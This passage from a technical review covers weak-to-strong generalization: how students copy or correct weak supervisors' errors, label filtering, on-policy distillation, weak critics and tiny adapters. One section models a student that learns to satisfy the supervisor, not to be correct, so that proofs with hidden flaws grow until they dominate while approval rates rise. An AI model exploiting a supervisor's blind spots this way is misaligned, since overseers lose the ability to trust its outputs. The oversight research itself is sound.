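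A student that follows this rule gets 95% of reviews right, compared with the supervisor's 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered half of the performance gap while copying every predictable mistake. Recovering part of the gap therefore doesn't show that a student has learned to report the truth.

### The same number of errors, but different kinds

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error in the labels matters. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. The weak supervisors used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

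The next experiment added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features and already made predictable errors. The student roughly matched that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as in the example of the long reviews.

Another experiment made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with simple fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The copying rule had become very short, because the student only had to repeat a word in the prompt.

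Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they should be able to fit more complicated patterns. This is possibly because the truth rule is simpler for a better pretrained model to describe, while another model's peculiar mistakes remain complicated. The pattern may not hold for human supervisors, because human misconceptions may be as easy as the truth for a model trained on human writing to describe.

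### What theory says about the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. They study students that predict numbers, and measure errors and disagreement by the average squared difference. Let f be the true function, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let E stand for the average over examples. Then

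E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − f)]

The student chooses the function closest to w among those it can represent. If the last term were negative, moving s slightly towards f would bring it closer to w, so s would not have been the closest. The last term must therefore be zero or positive, which gives

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

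The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it can also represent any mixture of two functions it can represent (convexity), and that it finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over all examples. Training only a linear final layer can satisfy the convexity condition. But if the student can also represent the supervisor's function, the best fit is a perfect copy and the guaranteed gain is zero. The theorem therefore covers mistakes that the student can't copy. Disagreeing with the supervisor is not enough by itself, because a student that disagrees at random has not found the best fit.

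A second version allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds penalties. If the student's best function has an average squared error of 0.01, the resulting penalty is on the order of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example.

Classifiers that output probabilities usually violate the convexity condition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes both this condition and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Its result has the same form, averaged over the randomness of training, plus an error term. The term disappears when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. Averaging removes the peculiarities of one supervisor but keeps any mistake that all the possible supervisors share.

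#### Correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct its supervisor's wrong labels and also generalize to examples the supervisor did not label. In their example, the supervisor is a crude program that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label.

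A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words. It then repeats the program's mistakes and has to guess on all other reviews. A student that represents the meaning of sentences can do better. Suppose a review says it is "incredible how dull this film is", and the program marks it positive. Many reviews with a similar meaning call the film horrible, and the program labels those correctly. If the student gives similar reviews similar answers, it can match the wrong label only by contradicting many correct ones.

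The proof assumes that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, that the student treats most neighbours alike, and that fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong. Lang and colleagues show how to check the first assumption on real data, and their own limited checks support it. It is likely to fail when mistakes cluster. If the supervisor misreads nearly all sarcastic reviews, for example, the nearest neighbours of a wrongly labelled review will have wrong labels too.

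#### Labels that are almost random

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show that a student can succeed even when it can copy the supervisor exactly and the supervisor does barely better than guessing. A supervisor that is right 51% of the time provides at most 0.0003 bits per label, so 1 bit requires about 3,500 labels.

In their model, the true answer depends on one direction among a very large number of features. The student's pretraining emphasises that direction more strongly than the supervisor's did. The weak labels contain a faint signal along it, while the supervisor's errors are spread over many other directions. The student's accuracy depends on λ, the ratio of the surviving signal to the noise:

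accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ) / π

This is 50% when λ is 0, 75% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 10. According to the theorem, as the problem grows, the student approaches perfect accuracy if it has enough weak labels and otherwise only guesses.

The same supervisor would repeat these errors, so they are not random. They do little harm because the student's features make them look almost like noise. The result also requires the student's features to emphasise the true direction, which amounts to a very favourable prior. The theorem sets an upper limit on the number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start copying the errors once it has many more labels than features.

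#### Limiting what the student stores

It might seem that a student could avoid copying by storing less about its training data. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, derive a limit on how far the average performance of the student can differ from the supervisor's. Leaving out constants, it is

√(disagreement on the training data) + (I(θ; Z) / n)^(1/4)

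where θ stands for the student's parameters, Z for its n training inputs, and I for the mutual information between them. If the student fits the weak labels perfectly and has unlimited data, both terms vanish and it performs exactly as well as the supervisor.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the student should keep some disagreement with the supervisor and not store too much about the training set. The second recommendation doesn't follow from the bound alone. The bound limits differences in both directions, so a larger second term allows the student to be better or worse than the supervisor. Low mutual information doesn't prevent copying either. A student that learned the supervisor's rule exactly from every possible training set would store nothing about the set it received, but would still repeat every mistake. Limiting stored information helps prevent the student from memorising individual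 labels, but doesn't stop it from learning a systematic error as a general rule.

### How many weak labels to use

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the number of useful labels has an upper limit even when the student has no advantage over the supervisor. Both fit a linear function with p weights, and the student trains until it matches the supervisor's labels exactly. With p or more labels, the student recovers all the supervisor's weights and copies it exactly. With fewer, it recovers only part of the supervisor's solution, mostly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions contain more signal than error, the student improves on the supervisor.

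The useful range of m depends on the data. When the inputs vary equally in every direction, losing part of the solution removes signal and error in the same proportion, so the student can't improve. If the student has more features than its supervisor, the limit can disappear. More labels help when the number of student features is the main constraint and is large enough.

The same paper cites a large study of language models in which more labels from a weaker teacher eventually eliminated the student's gain, even when the student was much larger. This agrees with the two-rule calculation, although the mechanisms differ.

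Training time can have a similar effect to the number of labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple two-layer networks and find that the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's if training stops at the best time. Leaving out constants, a supervisor error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01. Other stopping times give a smaller improvement or none. The best time can be calculated in such a model, but a supervisor of a real student would have to guess it.

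Using fewer labels or training for less time does not remove a supervisor's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models fine-tuning as a compromise between what the student learned earlier and the weak labels. If both are biased, in general no fixed compromise converges on the truth as the data grows.

### Which weak labels to trust

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value if the student copies some mistakes and corrects others. A supervisor that makes random errors on 20% of examples could produce a better student than one that makes predictable errors on 10%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) therefore proposes weighting several supervisors by the errors that a particular student inherits from them. This requires some correct labels, but the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on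 the size of the student's representation.

Another approach is to discard individual labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers and then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the same number of training examples in the last three columns:

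| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels came close to correct ones in most cases. They did better than correct labels for one of the chess students but fell far short for the other. The general-knowledge result is less impressive than it looks because, by the usual measure, the student had already recovered 78% of the performance gap before any training, which left little room for improvement.

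The benefit in chess came mainly from the choice of examples. About 95% of the trusted Qwen labels matched the answer key, and replacing the other 5% with the key's answers slightly lowered the score, to 43.6%. Many of the supposedly wrong moves were good alternatives. The filter also tended to select easier puzzles, but choosing equally easy puzzles at random didn't help the larger students.

In the two-rule calculation, filtering reduces the advantage of copying. If the share of wrong labels falls from 47% to 2%, the copying rule saves 0.14 bits per label instead of almost 1, so it needs about seven times as many labels to beat the other rule. But a perfect filter would remove every example that the supervisor labeled wrongly. The remaining labels would fit both rules equally well, and the student's choice would depend on its prior.

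The filter also needs outside information, because it learns from correctly labelled questions. It worked on new datasets with the same kind of answer, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves. It judges only final answers, so it can't tell which step of a long solution is wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead trains a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and uses the student's own answers for those. This avoids some of the supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor still has to label the questions that are hardest for the student.

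### What changes with long outputs

A demonstration by a weak supervisor carries far more information than a label, but much of that information is about the supervisor. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit proof, 600 bits recorded free choices such as wording. If the proof is wrong, some of the other 400 bits lead the student away from good proofs.

The two-rule illustration extends to written demonstrations. Suppose that knowing a writer's habits saves the student 0.05 bits per token, or 50 bits per 1,000-token demonstration. If describing the writer takes 1,000 bits more than describing good proofs in general, copying the writer gives the shorter total description after 20 demonstrations. In the earlier case, with yes-or-no labels and a 10% error rate, this took 2,132 labels.

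However, copying a writer's style is mostly harmless, and the student could also learn to write correct proofs in that style. Only the bits saved by predicting mistakes favour copying the mistakes too. If predicting mistakes saves 5 of the 50 bits per demonstration, and describing the mistakes takes another 1,000 bits, copying them gives a net saving after 200 demonstrations.

Strong students can still learn from weak demonstrations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weak model's attempts at multi-step interactive tasks, including failed attempts, and the students outperformed the weak model. The best method arranged the attempts in a tree and searched for good combinations of steps. In the experiments, students recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert attempts.

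#### Verdicts on work the supervisor cannot fully judge

A verdict doesn't describe the supervisor's style, but many different rules could explain a verdict on a long output. For example, a supervisor might require any of 20 features in a proof, such as valid algebra, references to known theorems or a confident tone. If a proof passes when it has all the required features, and the student doesn't know which ones are required, there are 2^20 possible rules, or about a million. A proof with all 20 features passes under every rule, so its verdict carries no information about which rule is correct, and a strong student may write such proofs most of the time.

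The hardest rules to separate are "the proof is sound" and "the supervisor finds no mistake". They give different answers only when the supervisor misjudges the proof, and in those cases the supervisor's verdict always matches the second rule.

Suppose 1% of the student's proofs contain a flaw that the supervisor always misses, and the supervisor judges all the others correctly. In 1,000 verdicts, about 990 fit both rules and 10 fit only approval. By the earlier formula, the verdicts favour approval by about 81 bits. If the 10 misleading verdicts were discarded, the rest would support both rules equally. Only the student's prior or information from another source can make the student prefer soundness.

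This logic applies to classification too, but there the student is more likely to have a strong prior for the right rule. For example, whether a review is positive is a familiar question with a simple answer. But it may be harder for a model to represent whether a research plan is good than whether people would approve of it. The closest test in the original experiments was predicting which of two chat replies a person preferred, and it had the lowest recovery. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this comparison clearly. Further training on the conversations, without the human ratings, improved recovery by about 10–20%.

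A student that learns from verdicts on its own outputs also influences which cases the supervisor sees. Suppose that at first 50% of its proofs are sound, 49% have obvious flaws and 1% have hidden flaws. The supervisor rejects every obvious flaw and passes every hidden one, but passes only 90% of the sound proofs because it finds some hard to follow. If each round of training keeps only the proofs that pass, in their existing proportions, about 98% of the proofs are sound after the first round. But the ratio of proofs with hidden flaws to sound proofs grows by a factor of 1/0.9 in every round, and after 38 rounds the flawed proofs are in the majority. The supervisor's pass rate rises throughout. To reverse this trend, the supervisor needs help finding the hidden flaws, for example from a critic that points to the step where a proof goes wrong.

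## Supervision richer than a verdict: worked steps, criticism and token-by-token feedback

A verdict on a 200-step proof carries at most one bit and doesn't show the student which step failed. A supervisor can give more information by writing out the steps, by scoring the student's text token by token, or by commenting on it in words. Each signal requires different knowledge:

| Signal | What the supervisor supplies | How it reaches the student | What the supervisor must know |
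|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | The working as well as the answer | The student learns to reproduce both | A correct method and how to carry it out |
| Token-by-token scores | A probability for every token the student wrote | Training makes each token more or less likely | How a good answer would continue from whatever the student has written |
| Written criticism | A comment on the student's answer | The student answers again with the comment in view | Something true that the student can use |

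### Worked steps

Two rules can give the same answer to nearly every question but reach it in different ways. A student that sees only answers may need hundreds of examples to tell the rules apart, while a student that also sees the working may need only a few. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this advantage. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the steps that a model writes before its answer.)

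Let g be the correct rule and h a different one. The measure starts from how often their working and answers both match:

I(g, h) = −ln P(g and h give the same steps and the same answer)

The CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest value of this among all the rules that get more than a fraction ε of answers wrong. It therefore depends on the bad rule that is hardest to expose. Suppose there are N possible rules, and the student picks any rule that fits every example it has seen. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with an error rate of at most ε, it needs no more than this many examples:

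with worked steps: (ln N + ln (1/δ)) / I(ε)

with answers only: (ln N + ln (1/δ)) / ε

The ratio I(ε)/ε is roughly the number of answer-only examples that one worked example replaces. For example, with 1,024 rules, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, answers alone require up to 993 examples. If every rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time also has a detectable mistake in its working on at least half of all inputs, I(ε) is at least 0.69. The ratio is then at least 69, and 15 worked examples are enough.

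The ratio depends on how the steps relate to the answer. If they are unrelated, the ratio is about 1, and the student gains nothing from seeing them. If the steps state the whole rule, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

Altabaa and colleagues calculated the ratio for two kinds of rule and checked it by simulation. The first kind is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a few internal states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The worked steps are the states it passes through. For strings of ten symbols, the ratio for learning the machine perfectly was about 600, and simulated students needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples with steps than without. Longer strings raised the ratio because each one uses more of the machine.

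The ratio is as high as 600 because answers carry very little information late in learning. A nearly correct machine gives the right answer for almost every string, so one more answer rarely reveals its error. The steps themselves may carry far fewer than 600 bits. If the machine had four states, a list of ten states could carry at most 20 bits.

The second kind of rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones, computing each new digit from a weighted sum of the previous eight. The student sees either all 16 new digits or only the last one. Here I(ε) was about 0.32, so the wrong rule that was hardest to detect matched the correct working on 73% of inputs. The ratio was about 6, and the simulated saving was about fivefold. The value of worked steps can therefore differ a hundredfold between tasks.

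These results assume that every step is correct and that the student can represent the rule that produced the steps. Under these assumptions I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so steps never hurt, but they can hurt if the assumptions fail. Altabaa and colleagues describe a student that could learn to give perfect answers from the answers alone but can't represent any rule that reproduces the supervisor's working. If it tries to match both the answers and the working, every rule looks equally bad and it learns nothing.

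Mistakes in the working can be just as harmful. If a student discarded every rule that contradicted an example, it would discard the correct rule at the supervisor's first mistake, even if the final answer was right. A supervisor also can't provide worked steps for problems it can't solve.

### A score for every token

In on-policy distillation the student does the writing, so the teacher doesn't have to produce a full solution. The teacher model reads the student's text and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The score is

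score = log₂ P_teacher(token) − log₂ P_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 1/16, the score is −3 bits, and training makes the token less likely. Averaged over tokens sampled from the student, the score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, so the score rises as the student becomes more like the teacher.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates these scores with a question about how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

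Thinking Machines estimates that token scores, unlike verdicts, carry more bits the longer the output is. To compare the two, the company trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. But it could learn so fast only because reinforcement learning had already searched for a good way to solve the problems, and token scores don't replace that search.

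#### How much of the gain comes from the teacher?

A teacher scores text that it would never have written, including text that follows a mistake. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) checked the scores that teachers gave to final answers in mathematics. It counted a score as misdirected if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave misdirected scores in 30.6% of cases, and a 235-billion-parameter teacher did so in 50.6%. The larger teacher gave negative scores to nearly all the student's answers, right or wrong.

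The student improved about as much when it trained only on solutions with misdirected scores. This is plausible because a teacher should expect a wrong answer after wrong reasoning, and its scores on the earlier reasoning may still have been sound.

In another experiment, Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave a fixed negative score to the 20% of tokens the student considered least likely. This worked about as well as the teacher's scores. Increasing the penalty where the student was more uncertain worked better still, with a score of 50.0% on AIME 2024 compared with 35.1% for ordinary distillation. As with random rewards, a student can improve a great deal without any information about which answers are correct.

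The choice of teacher can matter a lot, however. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, trained the same small Qwen model with two teachers, on problems that both had solved or that both had failed in a single attempt. The table shows the average gain on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
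| 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Ordinary 8-billion-parameter model | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Mostly negative scores are apparently not enough on their own, since the second teacher should then have helped more. The first teacher's scores evidently contained something useful, though the teacher didn't need the answers to the training problems to provide it. Yang and colleagues think the student learned where to keep several lines of reasoning open. They altered a teacher's uncertainty while keeping its preferences between tokens, and found that a successful teacher's pattern of uncertainty was enough to improve the student.

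To estimate the teacher's own contribution, one could subtract the gain from a fixed negative score, as with random rewards.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher, which can make a student worse if it is already better than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 to match a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%.

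The teacher had improved from 28.5% through reinforcement learning, though, so Feng and colleagues transferred only that improvement. They compared the teacher with its earlier version and rewarded the student for tokens that reinforcement learning had made the teacher more likely to produce. The same student then rose to 63.1%, and a stronger one rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use the difference to construct an artificial teacher. At each token, its probabilities are proportional to

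P_student × (P_better / P_worse)^α

where P_student comes from a frozen copy of the original student, the other two probabilities come from a pair of smaller models, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and α is 1. The student gives the first one a probability of 10%, the worse small model gives it 5%, and the better one 20%. The artificial teacher then gives it about 35%. Where the two small models agree, the student keeps its own probabilities, so weaknesses that the pair share mostly cancel out.

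The student in the experiments was Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks:

| Supervision | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Scores from a 4B expert trained with reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 4B expert compared with its earlier version | 51.8 | 60.9 |
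| Ordinary 4B model compared with a 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B model with a correct hint compared with a wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The largest gain came from a small expert that scored 48.8% in mathematics, far above the student's 17.0%, so it is not really a case of weak supervision. It does show that a student can end up better than the expert it learns from. In the last two rows, both small models were weaker than the student, so the gains of 6.0 and 1.4 points in mathematics are better evidence about weak supervisors.

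The student also improved outside mathematics. After it trained with the mathematics expert and the expert's earlier version, the student's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%. On a test of instruction-following, ordinary distillation lowered the score from 26.3% to 25.9%, while the difference method raised it to 27.0%.

These methods still depend on someone knowing what counts as better. The expert learned from checked answers, and the hints came from known solutions. The comparison between model sizes needs no checked answers or known solutions, but using it means assuming that the differences between a larger model and a smaller one are worth amplifying.

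Subtracting one model from another doesn't remove errors that the better model learned during its extra training. Feng and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the difference between the two versions equals the reward used to train the weak model, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. If that reward came from a judge with a blind spot, the stronger student receives it too.

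### What a comment is worth

A comment may contain a hundred words and tell the student nothing useful. To count its contribution, compare the student's chance of giving a correct answer with and without it:

value of a comment = log₂ P(correct answer | question, comment) − log₂ P(correct answer | question)

If any acceptable answer counts as correct, these probabilities are pass rates, and the comment's value is the number of bits of selection it saves.

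For example, suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard. The student has to prove that dominoes, each two squares long, can't cover the remaining 62 squares exactly. It has never seen the puzzle and finds a proof once in 512 attempts. The supervisor offers a ten-word hint: "Each domino covers one black square and one white square." The student now succeeds half the time, so the hint is worth

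log₂ (1/2) − log₂ (1/512) = −1 + 9 = 8 bits

After the hint, the student works out on its own that opposite corners have the same colour and that removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, then writes the proof. Before the hint, a verdict on one of its attempts would have carried 0.02 bits on average, so about 390 verdicts would have carried 8 bits. The hint makes the student's search much shorter, as judged stages do.

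The same ten words would be worth at most 1 bit to a student that already succeeds half the time, and almost nothing to one that can't count squares. A misleading comment that lowers the pass rate from 50% to 5% is worth −3.32 bits.

A comment that helps a lot on one question doesn't necessarily teach the student a method. *Critique-GRPO* distinguishes three kinds of comment: a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, and a step-by-step evaluation. If a question has a short answer, such as 7/25, telling the student the answer raises the pass rate on that question to nearly 100%, but may not help with the next one. To find out whether a comment teaches anything general, one has to test the student on new questions after training.

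It is also hard to judge a comment by its wording. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found very similar keywords in hints that led small models to correct answers and hints that didn't. A comment's effect on the student's answers is a more reliable measure.

### Weak critics

A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak models can help stronger ones in this way. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model answers again using the question, its first answer and the comment.

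In the main tests, a 3.8-billion-parameter model commented on the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond. On average, the comments provided roughly 0.23 bits on IFEval and 0.04 bits on GPQA Diamond, although gains on some questions may have offset losses on others.

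The researchers also reused selected comments. A "helpful" comment had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "harmful" comment had done the reverse, where such comments existed. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in 16:

| Comments | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A new comment on each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
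| One helpful comment reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| One random comment reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| One harmful comment reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, the harmful comments removed the whole benefit, so the content of the comments mattered. On IFEval, scores rose 10 points even with harmful comments, compared with 13 points with new comments. Much of the improvement on IFEval may come from a second try at following the instructions. A control in which the strong model revises its answer without any comment would separate the effect of the comments from the effect of a second try.

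To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues used the strong model as its own teacher. One copy receives the comment and scores every token of the original answer. A second copy, without the comment, learns to match the first copy's probabilities. Then the improved model writes new answers, the critic comments on them, and the process repeats.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7% and ended almost as high. On 121 science questions, with smaller models, it rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% after the final round. I put more weight on the final scores because picking the best round requires the test answers.

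The researchers supervised this training alongside the critic, keeping a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. If no one can check the revised answer, this filter can't be used, and misleading comments get through.

Other evidence suggests that a critic needs its own training. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a language model corrected Chinese grammar with help from a critic. Detailed comments from a critic trained for the task raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 19.0 to 46.4, while an untrained critic made the corrections worse. When the trained critic's comments were reduced to "Incorrect; please try again", the model found slightly more errors but also made many more unnecessary changes, because the comments no longer included where the error was or what was wrong.

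### When detail does harm

Detailed feedback reduces the number of examples a student needs only to the extent that the feedback is correct. A mistaken verdict can reinforce an error only after the student has made it. If the student has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a particular false step, it would need about a million attempts before a verdict could reward that step. A mistaken demonstration can show the student that step immediately, supplying 20 bits of surprisal in favor of the error.

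Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse an expert who may make a random error at any step. They prove that the number of demonstrations a student needs can grow exponentially with their length. After an error, the rest of the demonstration continues from a position the expert should never have reached, so long demonstrations rarely show the correct late steps. At an error rate of 5% per step, only about one 200-step demonstration in 28,500 is error-free.

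If the student writes and the same unreliable expert suggests a next step at each point, the number grows at most with the square of the length. A bad suggestion then affects the feedback at one point but doesn't become part of the text that later steps build on. In experiments with modular addition and school mathematics, a method based on this theory did much better than imitation when the expert was unreliable.

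The theory covers errors that are random in a known way, or unknown errors that don't concentrate too heavily on one wrong step. It gives no guarantee when a supervisor makes the same mistake every time.

For comments, the reliability that a critic needs depends on how good the student already is. Suppose a wrong comment cuts the pass rate to a tenth, and a right comment raises it as shown:

| Pass rate without a comment | With a right comment | With a wrong comment | Share of comments that must be right to break even |
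|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 53% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A critic that is usually wrong can still help with problems that the student nearly always fails, but it does harm when the student is usually right, because there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Allspark*, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote alternate passages of a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The larger model solved 96.9% of a set of mathematics problems alone and 93.0% with an untrained small model. Training the small model to solve problems by itself lowered the pair's score further, to 89.8%.

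The researchers then changed the small model's training goal to writing passages that lead the larger model to a correct answer. With these passages, the larger model solved 96.1% of the mathematics problems, still slightly fewer than it solved alone. On logic questions, where it had more room to improve, its score rose from 81.2% to 82.8%, a difference of two questions out of 128.

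## How little information adapts a pretrained model

A pretrained model that can almost do a task may need very little supervision to do it well. Researchers have tried to measure how much information training must add by counting the judgments the model receives, limiting how many numbers training can change, searching for short programs that adapt the model, and tracking how unlikely each new label is under the model's predictions as it learns.

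### Counting the verdicts

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a large model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Together, the corrections are called an adapter. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the correction is one column of 4,096 numbers multiplied by one row of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

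Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares such adapters with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In one experiment, the company used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. With one verdict per attempt, the supervision carries at most

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter has room for about 6 million bits, almost 20 times as many as the verdicts can carry. If the verdicts are the only source of new information, the adapter should do as well as full fine-tuning, and it did, within the noise of the experiment. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it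 harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

Demonstrations could exceed the same adapter's capacity. At about 1 bit per token, 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each take about 10 million bits to memorise. In the company's experiments with demonstrations, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, with smaller adapters falling behind sooner. Learning what the demonstrations have in common takes fewer bits than memorising them, but the company does not establish how many.

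The limit of about 1 bit per attempt follows from how the training algorithm calculates each update. It multiplies a direction in which to change the weights, which depends only on the text the student wrote, by the advantage, a number that compares the attempt's reward with the average. The student could calculate the direction without a supervisor, so the update can't contain more information about what the supervisor rewards than the entropy of the advantage. This argument covers only algorithms of this type. A student that also learned to predict how its environment responds could get more information from each attempt.

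The true number of bits may be far below 320,000, because the verdicts can't carry more information than the answer key. If each answer carries 4 bits, as in the wind-speed problem, the key carries only 40,000 bits.

The experiment can't show how many bits the model used, either. An adapter that can hold 6 million bits would also have matched full fine-tuning if the task had required 3 million. Thinking Machines got the same result with a Qwen model on a larger set of harder problems, and predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which involved 5.3 million attempts. A tighter estimate requires testing adapters small enough that they could be too small to hold what the task requires.

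### Shrinking the update

Morris and colleagues developed a much smaller adapter, TinyLoRA. It takes the most important directions in each weight matrix and generates fixed random combinations of them. Training adjusts only how much of each combination to add. Groups of matrices can share these amounts, so the total can fall to 13 trainable numbers, or even one.

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The random combinations don't add to this total, because a receiver who has the original model and the recipe can regenerate them. A few more bits would cover choices in the recipe, such as which matrices share a setting.

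The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school word problems with numerical answers. They used either reinforcement learning or written solutions:

| Parameters trained | Size of update | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 bits | 95% | 84% |

During reinforcement learning, the model went through the 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it received about 90,000 verdicts. The trained model can have kept at most 208 bits from them, less than 1 bit for every 400 verdicts. That is about 0.03 bits per problem, far too little to store the answers, so whatever the update contains must be useful on many problems.

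Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training only had to change its style. For example, learning to write longer solutions may take few parameters and can greatly improve results. This would fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes a model's most likely token at only a few percent of positions.

The comparison with imitation is less clear. Imitation may need more capacity because the model has to learn wording as well as method, but it may also need more because the model did not write the solutions it imitated. The researchers note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

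The size of the improvement also depends on the starting score. In another of the paper's tables, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and a 13-parameter update trained on harder problems raises this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The 88.2% comes from an earlier study with a different setup. If the model can score that high without training, part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in the way required by the setup where that gain was measured.

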